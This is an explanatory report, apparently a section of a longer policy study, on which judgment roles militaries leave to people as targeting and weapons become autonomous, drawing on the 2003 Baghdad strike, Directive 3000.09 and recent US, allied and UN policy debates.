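# The roles militaries leave to people as weapons become more autonomous

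## Where people stand in the chain from finding a target to striking it

Weapon autonomy is a weapon's capacity to carry out part of an attack, such as finding, following or hitting a target, without a person directing that part. It is older than current AI. The United States fielded the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems in the 1980s, and both could fire automatically on incoming missiles and aircraft once operators switched them into that mode, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note in *Beyond Targeting* (2026). Since then, software has also taken over much of the work outside the weapon itself, including searching images for targets, ranking them and sending orders to the units that fire.

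People still have roles at every stage, from finding a target to striking it. Soldiers report what they see, and sometimes draw fire so that others can see where it comes from. Officers approve targets. Operators supervise groups of machines, or take the controls when one fails. Commanders set limits before a launch and answer for the result afterward. A residual role is a job left to people after machines have taken over the rest of a task. The debate over these roles is mostly about whether the people in them still judge the use of force or only appear to.

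The roles are easiest to place along the kill chain, the military term for the sequence from finding and identifying a target to striking it and assessing the result. The steps in US doctrine are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, where "fix" means pinpointing the target's location and "target" means choosing a weapon and getting permission to use it.

### A strike in Baghdad, 2003

On April 7, 2003, in the third week of the US-led invasion of Iraq, an American B-1B bomber destroyed a house in the al-Mansur district of Baghdad. US intelligence believed that Saddam Hussein was meeting there, perhaps with one or both of his sons. People did most of the work involved in the strike, and two accounts describe much of it. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* draws on interviews with officials and residents. *B-1B Crew Details Mission Against Leadership Target*, a military news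 story by Garamone (2003), quotes the crew a day after they flew.

US intelligence reportedly found the target by intercepting a call on a Thuraya satellite phone, whose GPS chip revealed its position, and reportedly had a human source to back this up. Today the Maven Smart System can do much of the searching. The US military uses it as a decision-support system, which is software that gathers intelligence, proposes or ranks targets, or suggests actions, but does not itself fire. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven. The system runs computer vision on data from many sensors to help soldiers pick out military targets. According to *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, after a satellite pass the algorithms mark objects such as towed artillery, radars and ships, and the whole staff sees the marks in real time.

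Analysts in 2003 then had to determine the location and who was there. The phone's position was accurate only to within 100 meters, an area of about 31,400 square meters, and Human Rights Watch could not establish how the military linked a particular phone to a particular man. The human source turned out to be wrong. Image-recognition software helps less at this step than at the one before, because a howitzer is recognizable from above, while a house looks the same whether or not a dictator is inside.

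*Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes a time-sensitive targeting team at the air operations center whose job was to estimate the danger to civilians before a strike and then choose a weapon that would reduce it. The US military already used a computer model that compared weapons, fuzes, angles of attack and times of day to make such estimates. There was little time to use it well before the al-Mansur strike. The explosions came 45 minutes after the tip, and the bomber needed about 12 of those minutes. That left roughly 33 minutes to interpret the intelligence, estimate the harm, prepare the mission and get a decision from US Central Command. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that the estimate was inadequate because of the rush.

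Maven now sends strike requests up the chain of command on a screen, where a person approves them. Developers also want to speed up the step before approval. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports on one such effort.

Controllers aboard a radar plane passed the al-Mansur mission to a B-1B that had just refueled. For Army artillery, Maven automates this handover. Once a person approves, the software sends the target data and fire orders to the guns. Air operations are less automated. Planned air missions still go through a 72-hour cycle, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no AI system that appeared to manage the whole cycle.

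Aboard the bomber, Lieutenant Colonel Fred Swan entered the coordinates and checked them three times. The crew of four released four 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs. Swan had not seen the target and did not know who had. He assumed that a controller on the ground could see it, and told Garamone that "he had to be there for us to get the coordinates." If the coordinates came from a phone, there may have been no controller. Some drones now carry out this part of the chain with no crew aboard and no working radio link.

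Damage assessment was the weakest step. Major General Stanley McChrystal, then a senior officer on the Joint Staff, told reporters that the military had "essentially a hole in the ground" and no firm knowledge of who had been on the site. The strike killed about eighteen civilians but not Hussein, whom US forces captured that December. Human Rights Watch counted fifty air strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion, none of which killed its intended target, and a senior Central Command official described damage assessment as "broken" because it could not keep up with operations. Maven can now store damage assessments next to the original target, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect language models to speed up the reading of mission reports. Faster reading would help a commander notice sooner that strikes were failing, but only if someone had gone to find out who had been killed.

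US commanders praised the 45 minutes at the time, and speed is still the usual measure. Probasco reports that in exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 time-critical targeting cell, which had drawn on more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If the same 20 people made them, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. The reduction in staff is impressive, but matching the 2003 cell is little evidence of accuracy, since that cell handled targets like al-Mansur.

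The pace of wartime strikes has risen too. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. They used AI tools to manage the data, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). People's role in starting the process may shrink further. In *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, Amoussou (2026) relays a Bloomberg report on an unpublished US targeting doctrine from April 2026. A person starts each action under the existing procedures, but under the new doctrine AI could start some steps while a person supervises.

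### Categories of weapon and kinds of loop

US policy classifies a weapon's autonomy by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out three categories.

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find and track candidates, rank them, time the shot and steer itself through the last part of its flight (terminal guidance), as long as the operator keeps the choice of target.
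- An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets itself, but a person watches and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. Formally it is a subtype of the autonomous weapon.

A "specific target group" is a discrete set of things, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A weapon that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group.

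Academic writers more often talk about a human "in the loop," who must approve each engagement, or "on the loop," who can only intervene to stop one. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to operator-supervised ones.

An operator who selects a formation of tanks makes one choice, but the weapons may carry out several attacks based on it. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the group, and how far the operator's original judgment would still apply if it did.

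Procedures can also move a weapon from one category to another. The Department of Defense counts a "fire and forget" homing missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The same missile, fired carelessly into a crowded area, would select its own target. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the person in the loop. Just Security compares the Altius with the Russian V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence describes as autonomous and that can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator involved. Such reports are better evidence of what a weapon can do than of what its users let it do in practice.

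These categories describe only weapons, and the Department of Defense excludes other systems, such as Maven, from the policy. An officer who approves a strike from a list compiled by software therefore counts as using a semi-autonomous weapon, or an ordinary one, however much the software has narrowed the choice.

### How tasks come to be left over

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, writing about air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better. They thought people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, generalizing from particular cases, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly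 and then erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once. The list suggests a simple division of labor in which each task goes to whichever does it better.

The tasks that people do better than machines change over time, so a force that assigned people their jobs by Fitts's list would have to keep reassigning them. As recently as 2015, Herr's *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* illustrated human advantage by noting that image recognition did not reliably pick out a stoplight from a moving car. Software now marks artillery pieces in satellite images for an entire corps staff, and people have lost at least part of their advantage in perceiving patterns.

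Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers regard operators as slow and unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Nobody planned these tasks as a job, and they often include the hardest parts of the work.

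The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Skills fade without practice, so the operator may be out of practice when something abnormal happens. Staying attentive is also hard. In an Air Force study that Herr cites, service members monitored a screen for icons of planes flying toward or away from each other, and their accuracy dropped by about 5 percent with each additional ten minutes, reaching 85 percent of full performance at 40 minutes. People also tend to accept a machine's output and miss what it did not flag, which psychologists call automation bias.

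Herr describes a military case in which pilots kept the hard part of a job after their superiors stopped preparing them for it. The case fits Bainbridge's argument well, although Herr does not use it for that purpose. In the 1960s American planners expected air-to-air missiles to make dogfighting obsolete, so the services largely stopped teaching it and bought the F-4 fighter without an internal gun. Pilots still had to dogfight over Vietnam, and in the first half of the air war the US lost one plane for every two it shot down. The Navy responded with realistic combat training and from 1970 to 1973 shot down more than twelve planes for each one it lost. The Air Force spent its money on better missiles and aircraft and did not improve.

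Bainbridge's account does not explain every role left to people. Some tasks stay with people because they cost less than the machines that would replace them, a point Herr makes about most military jobs. People approve targets because law, policy or a commander requires it, though it is technically possible to connect a target list directly to a weapon. The approver's role can therefore easily become a formality, since the system will run just as well if the person simply approves every target.

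### Rules that call for judgment

The law of war imposes three requirements on anyone who plans or orders an attack, set out in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the principles.

Distinction means attacking only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. Whoever plans the strike has to know what the target is, and treat it as civilian if in doubt. At al-Mansur, whether the house could be attacked under this rule depended on who was in it.

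Under proportionality, an attacker must call off a strike if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." A computer can estimate how many people a blast will kill, but somebody then has to weigh those deaths against the military gain, and the treaty doesn't say how to compare two such different things. In 2003, US forces used a casualty threshold to decide who would make that judgment, though it did not define what counted as excessive. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to personally authorize any strike with an estimate above thirty civilian casualties.

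The duty to take precautions in attack requires attackers to verify the target, choose the weapon and time that will spare the most civilians, warn civilians where circumstances allow, and cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is the wrong one. Attackers must do what is "feasible," and again someone must judge on the spot what that is. Human Rights Watch argued that continuing leadership strikes after so many had failed could itself breach this duty, so the judgment applies to the whole series of attacks as well as to each one.

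These rules require someone to make the assessment while it can still affect the attack, but none of them requires a person to fire the weapon.

### Five conditions of judgment

Official standards do not settle whether a person has really made the decision to strike. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a phrase with no agreed definition. A more concrete test is whether the person meets five conditions. These do not come from any treaty or manual, and are used here only to compare roles.

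- Information: the person knows enough about the target and its surroundings to form a view, including something that does not come from the machine under review.
- Time: there is long enough to use that information.
- Competence: the person has the training to understand both the situation and the ways the machine goes wrong.
- Authority to refuse: the person may say no without breaking an order.
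- Effect: a refusal changes what happens.

Stanislav Petrov met all five conditions. In September 1983 he was the duty officer for the Soviet satellite warning system when it reported that the United States had launched a handful of nuclear missiles. According to Herr, Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would be larger. Ground radars did not confirm the launch, and he knew that the new satellites and their computers could make mistakes. He had minutes to decide, which was enough time. As duty officer he could declare a false alarm, and doing so kept the warning from becoming a possible reason for retaliation. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

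In a hypothetical opposite case, a conscript with one day's training has a tablet that shows a map coordinate and a ten-second countdown. He has orders to press "confirm" every time, and if he doesn't, the weapon launches anyway when the countdown ends. He meets none of the conditions, although an organizational chart would still show a person at that point in the chain.

Most real people fall somewhere in between, as Swan did over Baghdad. He was competent and had time to check his typing three times, but he had no information about who was in the house, and checking the coordinates could not provide any. It is also doubtful that a refusal would have changed much. His wing always had one B-1B over Iraq and another on its way, so the job might have passed to the next crew.

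Which of the conditions tends to fail varies among the roles below, depending largely on where each role falls in the chain.

| Role | Place in the chain | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Finding and identifying | Reports what they see or hear |
| Bait, tripwire or target | Finding | Draws an attack or movement that exposes the enemy |
| Approver | Deciding | Accepts or rejects a proposed target |
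| Supervisor of many machines | Tracking to striking | Watches several machines and intervenes in some |
| Fallback operator | Wherever a machine fails | Takes over the task |
| Setter of limits | Before launch | Fixes the area, the duration and the permitted targets |
| Person who answers for the result | After the strike | Explains the outcome and bears responsibility for it |

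## What written doctrine requires of people

Written military policy gives duties to designers, commanders and operators, who then have to work out who watches, who approves and who takes over when something fails. It seldom names roles such as supervisor or fallback operator. The United States has published some of the most detailed rules, and in June 2026 its president ordered the military to revise them.

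### Directive 3000.09

The three categories of weapon in US policy come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal order that binds the whole department, including the armed services. The first version dates from 2012. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) describes the directive as one of the first policies of its kind and finds that the 2023 update made it clearer without changing much. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, told reporters the same when the update came out. According to Breaking Defense, he added that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." Its effect therefore depends on what it requires of the people who build, approve and use the weapons.

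The best-known rule in U.S. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. A weapon complies if its users are able to exercise that judgment, even if on a given day they don't. A separate rule requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force.

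Neither rule requires a person to approve each engagement. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official describes the directive as keeping a human operator "in the loop," but the directive provides for weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input.

The main duties fall on these people:

| Who | What the directive requires of them |
|---|---|
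| Designers | Build controls that a trained operator can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear steps for switching functions on and off |
| Testers | Try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unexpected behavior, and test again after changes |
| The services, as trainers | Certify that operators can exercise appropriate judgment, and teach them what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do |
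| Operators | Use the weapon with appropriate care and within the law |
| Combatant commanders | Use each weapon only as its designers, testers and approvers intended, and seek new approval before going beyond that |

Of the five conditions of judgment, the directive covers competence most fully. Its rules on information require the interface to report the state of the weapon, but they don't specify what the operator must know about the target or whether any of that information must come from a second source. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision. It also has no rule on refusal, so an operator who objects to a strike has to rely on general military law about unlawful orders.

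Under the directive's definition, the operator of an operator-supervised weapon can stop it. For other weapons that use AI, the department's ethical principles call for a way to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves, but they don't specify who would notice the misbehavior.

The firmest protection is that a weapon must finish its engagements within a period and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator. Somebody must therefore choose the period and area before launch, and for some weapons that may be the last time anyone exercises judgment. The rule also creates a fallback role, because an operator who has not been following the attack may have to give input when a weapon reaches its limits.

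These requirements guard against weapons doing what people did not intend. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. Designers must reduce the risk of one to an "acceptable" level, which under the definition does not mean avoiding risk by never engaging targets. A directive on weapons does little to correct faulty intelligence behind an intended strike. At al-Mansur, the bombs landed where the crew meant them to, but the intelligence was wrong.

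The directive also excludes cyber weapons, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles and mines, even though a mine detonates without a person choosing its target. The omission that matters most for people's roles today is decision-support software such as Maven. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the department agreed, the directive's rules on testing, training and interfaces would also apply to the software used by officers who approve targets from a list. The directive currently requires arms makers to give drone operators an understandable screen, but it requires nothing similar for the person who decides where to send the drone.

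### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review it both times. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

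In the first review, reviewers verify that the design allows for human judgment in the weapon's expected use, that its targeting logic and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. By the second review, demonstrations must have shown that operators can use the weapon with appropriate judgment, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, and lawyers must have finished their work. An approved weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. When developers update software often, whoever decides which changes are substantial controls much of how often the weapon is reviewed again.

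Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft with people on them against sudden or mass attacks, and that fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again firing only at equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer might.

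The second and third exemptions rely on human supervision and on limiting targets to objects, but neither safeguard is complete. Military equipment includes crewed aircraft, so a target may have people inside it, and a supervisor facing a mass attack has very little time to tell one track on a screen from another. Still, the exemptions do not cover a weapon that selects individual people to kill without an operator choosing them. The directive does not forbid such a weapon, but always requires it to go through the senior review.

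The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. A waiver lifts the requirement for senior approval but leaves the design and training duties in place. A program can also avoid the review by classifying its weapon as semi-autonomous. The department is supposed to document each decision that an exemption applies. That decision could be hard to make in a case like the swarm sent after a scattered tank formation.

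The review is hard to evaluate. Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that before the 2023 update, no part of the department had ever triggered the complete process. The services may have avoided building weapons that needed it, or classified their weapons in ways that avoided it. Nine months after the update, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was staying quiet about its reviews. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell how many weapons the three officials have reviewed or whether they have rejected any.

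Some of the offices meant to check the machines are also short of people and money. The director of operational test and evaluation approves test plans for the largest weapons programs, and the latest Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office that the Pentagon put in charge of responsible AI in 2022 had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to a finding by Congress's auditors reported in Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

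### The overdue update

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline was September 3, but by December 2 no updated text or official explanation for the delay had appeared in public. The latest public version is still the one from January 2023.

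The memorandum gives only general guidance on the update's contents. The new directive must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities," and it must fit the administration's wider policy of faster adoption. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment." Its closest requirement is "controllability," which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed." That is a supervisor's work, so a directive rewritten around this definition could satisfy the president without assigning anyone to approve targets in advance.

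The memorandum does more to build competence, ordering a curriculum, due within 120 days, to train national security personnel in what current AI can and cannot do. It also makes commanders accountable "at every level of command," but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, bias, surveillance and privacy, not strikes.

The same document revoked President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its "associated guidance." A framework published with the Biden memorandum had barred agencies from taking the human out of the loop in presidential decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

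Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that 90 days might be too short to work out how the changes would affect the safety of American troops. He first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. He also warned that an accident could lead an ally to withdraw access to bases or airspace, which would give adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Military planners therefore have a reason to want strong human checks besides the law and the protection of civilians.

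The rewrite also follows a dispute over whether a company may limit how the military uses its software. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercion of a major US technology firm. The June memorandum then ordered agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the military depends on.

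A supplier's safeguards are limits set before launch by people outside the chain of command. The government argues that commanders answer for the use of force and so should decide its limits, without a vendor's veto. But without the vendors' limits, the remaining ones are the law of war and a directive that officials are rewriting. The two sides were also arguing over the term "fully autonomous" weapons, which the directive doesn't contain, although it does define autonomous weapons. Just Security links the dispute to this lack of shared definitions and favors updating the directive's definitions without replacing them.

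### Targeting doctrine and AI that starts the process

Separate documents cover doctrine for choosing targets. According to Bloomberg, under the unpublished joint targeting doctrine of April 2026, AI is expected to initiate actions under human control. Some retellings have gone further, including the Russian outlet Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), or "The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars." Starting a targeting process is different from choosing its target, and the reported wording keeps a person in control throughout.

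Even so, the change would alter the analyst's job. An analyst who starts the process needs a reason to look at a particular building or vehicle. If software starts it, the analyst needs a reason to stop a case that is already under way. An analyst who is busy or unsure will tend to let the case continue, whereas under the old arrangement the same analyst would have tended not to start one. The phrase "under human control" covers both a supervisor who examines every case and one who only glances at them as they come in.

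Because Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, the military can move people from initiating the earlier steps of the kill chain to supervising them without revising the directive. People who look only at the directive would miss this change.

### What the Senate would put into law

Congress may settle some of these questions in law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the annual defense authorization act. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and wants the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

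The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but puts the duty somewhere else. Under the directive, designers must make judgment possible. Under the draft, the department would have to "ensure personnel exercise" it, so a well-designed weapon whose operators approve everything without looking could break the rule. The draft then lists what systems must have:

- supervision by human operators;
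- a way to intervene or to terminate;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The first two items describe a supervisor, and the third gives the fallback operator a legal basis. Monitoring data would help with the information condition, provided it covers the target as well as the machine. The records matter for the person who answers for the result, because without them an investigator may be unable to find out why a weapon struck what it did. A separate provision would create a central repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

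It is less clear how the rule on supervision would apply to a drone that loses its radio link and finishes the attack by itself. If supervision means that somebody can step in at any moment, such a drone would seem to break the rule, even though it is useful because it works when the enemy is jamming the signal. If supervision is only required until the link is lost, the rule would change little.

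The draft would also prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop the military from using AI to pick nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

Several other bills appeared around the same time. The committee took much of its text from one by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and parts from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). Small differences in wording can have large effects. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon uses the words "select and engage," while another bill before the U.S. Congress uses "identify, select, or engage." Read literally, the "or" would cover a homing missile that a pilot aims at one particular tank, because the missile completes the engagement alone. A law with this definition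 would need broad exceptions to avoid covering much of the existing arsenal.

None of this was law by the beginning of December. The House passed its version of the act on July 22, by 216 votes to 212. POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, reported in September that a 50–46 vote had failed to bring the Senate's version to the floor, and that negotiators from the two chambers might work from the committee's text instead. They could keep, weaken or drop the provisions on human judgment.

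The committee also wants a new command responsible for training, doctrine and operations for robotic and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced one before Congress had acted (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is supposed to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its planners want the services to create career fields for robotics, so some jobs left to people may soon become specialist careers with their own training. The command's approved mission focuses on cheap mass production, adaptation and "winning the cost exchange," and does not mention human judgment.

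### Britain, NATO and other states

British policy is more explicit than American policy about the forms human involvement can take. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes the Ministry of Defence's position as "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement." *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the ministry's 2022 policy paper, requires such involvement in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. Its two examples are supervising the weapon in real time and exercising control by setting its operating limits beforehand. A British operator could therefore comply without watching the attack, if someone has set the limits properly.

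The detailed rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024, which sets "appropriate human oversight" as the standard. It also requires defense organizations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, who check how their organizations manage the risks. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. That principle covers AI in general, and applying it to weapons would still require deciding whether limits set before launch count as keeping control.

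NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and revised its AI strategy in 2024. The principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and state that "clear human responsibility shall apply." They also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles set out what the allies have in common, and each ally decides who does what. A country could meet the requirement for clear responsibility by naming a commander who answers for a strike, even if that commander had no practical way to judge it.

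China's clearest public statements on autonomous weapons are papers for diplomats, not orders to its own forces. In a paper submitted to UN talks in 2018, China listed five characteristics of autonomous weapons: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention or control during the whole task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. In a 2022 paper, China called weapons of this kind unacceptable and described acceptable ones as always under human control and able to be suspended at any time. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, one that a person can switch off falls outside the category. On that reading, China's position keeps a role for someone who can stop the weapon but doesn't guarantee that anyone approves its targets.

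In its papers for the talks, Russia accepts that people should remain in control but insists that each state may choose the forms and methods of control. It considers existing law sufficient and opposes a new treaty. Its position does not require a particular person at any particular point in the chain, so it is compatible with weapons such as the V2U.

Israel's public rules on this subject mostly concern software that proposes targets. The Israel Defense Forces said in 2024 that their directives require analysts to examine each proposed target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own restrictions. As stated, this demands more than anything in Directive 3000.09, because the approver must look for evidence beyond the machine's output. The directives are not public, so outsiders cannot tell from the statement how long an analyst must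 spend or what counts as independent.

Ukraine has endorsed a political declaration on military AI that the United States drafted in 2023. It says that people who develop and use these systems should take appropriate care and be trained to understand the systems' limits. The declaration is not legally binding and does not require a person to approve each strike. It therefore does not rule out drones that complete an attack after losing contact with their operators, as can happen under the heavy jamming Ukraine faces.

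### Talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has led the talks since 2017. In 2019 it agreed on guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. That principle makes people answerable for the result but is much less definite about their role in the tasks that come before it.

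The group's more recent drafts go further, calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and treating limits on targets, duration and area as ways to achieve it. This wording combines two rival standards. The United States prefers "judgment," which a commander can exercise hours before an attack. Many other states and campaigners prefer "control," by which they mean that a person can understand and direct what the weapon does. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants firmer rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. US policy would permit such a weapon if the senior officials approved it.

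In September 2025, forty-two states said in a joint statement that the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. But the group works by consensus, and Russia and others do not want a treaty. The General Assembly decides by majority vote, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Such a resolution can keep the subject on the agenda but cannot require any army to leave particular decisions to people.

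### Is "appropriate" a standard?

Nearly all of these texts use the word "appropriate" or a similar word. American officials have defended the word at the UN, arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. In their view, judgment can consist of broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manual control over it.

Missile defense is the best example for this argument. The crew of a ship under attack by twenty missiles does not have time to approve each shot, and a law requiring it would get sailors killed without protecting any civilians. But the same hands-off approach would be reckless for a drone that searches a town for fighters. A standard that covers both cases has to be either flexible or a long list of rules for particular weapons, which would soon be out of date.

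Flexibility also helps because a fixed rule about where in the chain a person must act can fail to secure human judgment. If a person must approve every engagement, a conscript can comply by pressing "confirm" at every prompt on his tablet, without judging anything. The same rule would prohibit a commander from using an autonomous weapon without approving each engagement, even after carefully limiting it to an empty stretch of sea and a two-hour window, which takes more judgment.

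Critics counter that nobody can say what would violate the standard. The Arms Control Association points out that the phrase, the central requirement of US policy, has lacked a clear definition. The department writes the standard, interprets it and decides in private whether a weapon meets it. The deputy secretary can waive the review. If almost any arrangement of people and machines can count as appropriate, the word reassures the public but requires little of the military.

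Directive 3000.09 is more specific about weapons than about the people who operate them. Much of what it requires of a weapon is specific enough for the weapon to fail. A confusing interface would break the rules, as would a drone that leaves its assigned area and keeps attacking. The directive requires operators to be trained and to take care, but it is hard to find a combination of workload, time pressure and thin evidence that it would clearly rule out. An operator with ten seconds per target and no independent information, for example, could still be a certified user of an approved weapon.

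The department could make its requirement less vague without setting a single rule for all weapons. For each weapon it approves, it could state what level of judgment it considers appropriate: what the operator must know, how many targets one person may handle in an hour, and when that person must stop the attack. A ship's missile defense and a hunting drone would then have different requirements that someone could check. The second of the two senior reviews already requires the military to demonstrate that people can exercise appropriate judgment with a weapon, so the reviewers must have decided in each case roughly what that means. They have not had to publish what they decided, or to show afterward that operators in the field worked that way.

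## People as sensors

US policy on autonomous weapons contains almost nothing about the people who first report a target. They work at the "find" and "fix" steps of the kill chain, where cameras, radars and radio intercepts do much of the same work. They include soldiers watching a treeline, civilians pointing their phones at the sky, and office workers marking up recorded drone footage.

### From an observation to a mark on a map

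Ukraine's forces share a picture of the battlefield through software called DELTA. It combines drone video, satellite images, sensor readings and reports from front-line troops on one map (Averre, 2026, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*). According to *Russia's War in Ukraine*, a study by the Estonian think tank ICDS, a target's coordinates then go to a command center, which passes a strike order to a combat unit.

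Observers have to fit what they saw into a form that others can use. US troops learn to report under six headings: size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment. A soldier might report three men with rifles walking west past a given grid reference at dusk. There is no heading for how sure the soldier is that the men had rifles. An officer listening over the radio may hear the soldier hesitate and ask about it. Once someone enters the report as an enemy symbol on a digital map, the symbol looks the same whether the soldier was sure or guessing.

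NATO intelligence staffs grade reports with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. The grade helps only if it stays attached to the report and someone looks at it before acting. People can also pass on a report without saying where the information came from or how old it is. The bomber crew over Baghdad did not know whether anyone had seen the house, and outdated intelligence was to blame for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, according to press reports.

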